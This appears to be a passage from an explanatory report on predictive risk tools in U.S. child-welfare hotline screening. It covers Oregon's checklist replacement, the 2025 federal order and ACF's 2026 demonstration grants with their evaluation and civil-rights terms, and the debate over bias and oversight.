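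Oregon's replacement was an SDM screening tool much like Washington's, with a legal checklist followed by questions about urgency. A draft of Evident Change's manual, *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures*, is dated November 2021. Oregon was therefore preparing the change at least five months before the national press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores, so the press coverage can't be the whole explanation.

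The screener marks every type of abuse or neglect that the report alleges, screens the report in if there is at least one, and closes it otherwise. The teacher's report would probably count as neglect through lack of supervision. If the mother is home again and nothing else suggests urgency, an investigator has 72 hours to respond. The limit is 24 hours if, for example, a child is hurt or in a hazardous place, and ten days for some reports in which the alleged abuser has died or no longer has contact with the child.

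One override still depends on a family's history. If screeners have closed three reports in a row about a household with a child under five, they must send the fourth for investigation even if it meets none of the criteria. This rule is far cruder than a model with 180 variables, but a parent or a judge can understand it immediately. Like the models, it is vulnerable to malicious reports, and a hostile neighbor could trigger it by calling four times.

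The problems in Illinois and Oregon call for different remedies. Illinois needed to check its percentages against what happened to children and to decide who should act on an alert. Part of its trouble came from trying to predict something very rare, which a better model could not have fixed. Oregon predicted a more common event and published its error rates, so outsiders could see the tool's strengths and the drawbacks of its correction. But those figures came from old records. To find out whether the tool increased disparities, the state would have had to compare screeners' decisions with and without the scores, as the trial in Larimer County did.

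### A federal push for predictive models

In an executive order of November 13, 2025, three years after Oregon's withdrawal, President Trump directed the Department of Health and Human Services to act within 180 days to expand states' use of predictive analytics and artificial intelligence. *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, lists three purposes for the tools: recruiting and keeping foster caregivers, matching them with children, and directing federal money where it works best. It does not mention hotline screening.

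The department's Administration for Children and Families (ACF) interpreted the task more broadly. Its March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, puts hotline screening first in its list of uses. It argues that most agencies rely on manual tools that are slow to complete and have "minimal predictive accuracy," and that automated models are more accurate and consistent.

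That description is fair to WARM but too harsh on SDM, whose highest and lowest risk groups had very different outcomes in California. The brief's claim that models can outperform such forms is better supported. The brief also cites randomized trials as evidence that predictive tools could improve safety and reduce disparities. The word "could" is important because the Larimer trial's estimates for injuries and racial gaps were both compatible with no effect.

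On May 28, 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilot projects. Its official notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered ten three-year awards of $400,000 to $600,000. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, which excluded counties such as Allegheny and Larimer, where researchers had done much of the testing. Projects could cover hotline intake, high-risk investigations, foster placements or staff workloads.

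ACF received 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. It chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, with projects expected to start on September 30. A full award is $200,000 a year for a whole state. Larimer County's tool cost about $140,000 a year, so the grants will probably pay for modest projects or part of larger ones.

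Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a plan to build and maintain the state's system internally rather than buy one from a vendor. This could avoid some of the Illinois program's secrecy, provided Nebraska publishes its results.

### Evaluation and civil rights terms

The notice requires every grantee to evaluate its project and monitor its model. An agency must explain how it will recalculate the model's weights, check whether its risk cutoffs suit local conditions, and let staff override the results. It must also involve families and community groups, protect confidential information and report to ACF twice a year.

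These terms would have helped in Illinois, where nobody seems to have checked the 90 percent cutoff against local outcomes before staff saw the scores. But the notice does not require a control group, an independent evaluator or any particular measure of child safety. A state could meet the terms by tracking how many workers used the tool and whether the project was on schedule.

The scoring of applications also gave evaluation little weight:

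| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Organizational capacity | 40 |
| Approach | 25 |
| Objectives | 15 |
| Evaluation | 10 |
| Budget | 10 |
| Alignment with ACF's priorities | 10 |
| Bonus for joining A Home for Every Child | 10 |

A Home for Every Child is an ACF initiative to raise the ratio of foster homes to children who need them. An agency could earn as many points by promising to join it as by writing an excellent evaluation plan. Some of the points for approach also depended on readiness to test and validate a model, so evaluation counted for slightly more than the points assigned to it.

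Grantees must obey the federal civil rights laws that apply to any grant, and the notice prohibits using the money for activities that discriminate by race, sex or other protected traits. It calls for applicants to show experience in reducing bias and explaining how a model works. It does not require them to measure whether the model affects racial groups or disabled parents differently.

The notice also bars grantees, to the extent the law permits, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. It does not explain how this fits with the request for experience in reducing bias. A cautious agency would probably avoid separate cutoffs by race, like Oregon's, and might decide not to study racial gaps at all. Without such a study, supporters and critics could not tell whether a tool was narrowing or widening the gaps.

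State law can limit these tools by restricting the data they use. Illinois officials thought they would need new legislation to keep records of unproven allegations, and the federal notice requires grantees to follow state, local and tribal privacy laws. Deleting records of unproven allegations protects families from old or malicious reports, but it also removes some of the history most useful for prediction.

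### The dispute over the program

Supporters argue that caseworkers already make these decisions with incomplete information, so predictive tools should be compared with current practice rather than with a perfect tool. FREOPP, a think tank, says the question is whether workers should keep making these decisions without modern analytical tools. Jason Baron, the economist who co-wrote the Northampton study, told StateScoop that predictive risk models exclude race and have not increased racial disparities in foster care placement. Northampton's results support the claim about disparities for one county, but not every model excludes race, since Oregon's used it as a variable.

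Critics have the same concerns about bias and surveillance as in Allegheny. Linda Spears, head of the Child Welfare League of America, made a more practical objection in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). She called predictive analytics a useful tool but said it would not fix everything that leads to poor decisions, especially during a worker shortage. The tools also cannot replace a strong workforce, according to an internal ACF report cited in the same article. Illinois's experience supports this, because alerts about children are useful only if someone has time to act on them.

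Alex Adams, the head of ACF, told StateScoop that the funded projects are for "decision support, not decision making." Staff in Allegheny County also make the final decision, but most of the change in the county's investigations came where the computer set a default.

The grants may turn out to be the smaller part of the federal effort. Adams encouraged other states to use a separate, open-ended program that pays half of their qualifying costs for predictive models. The evaluation terms in the grant notice apply only to the ten grantees.
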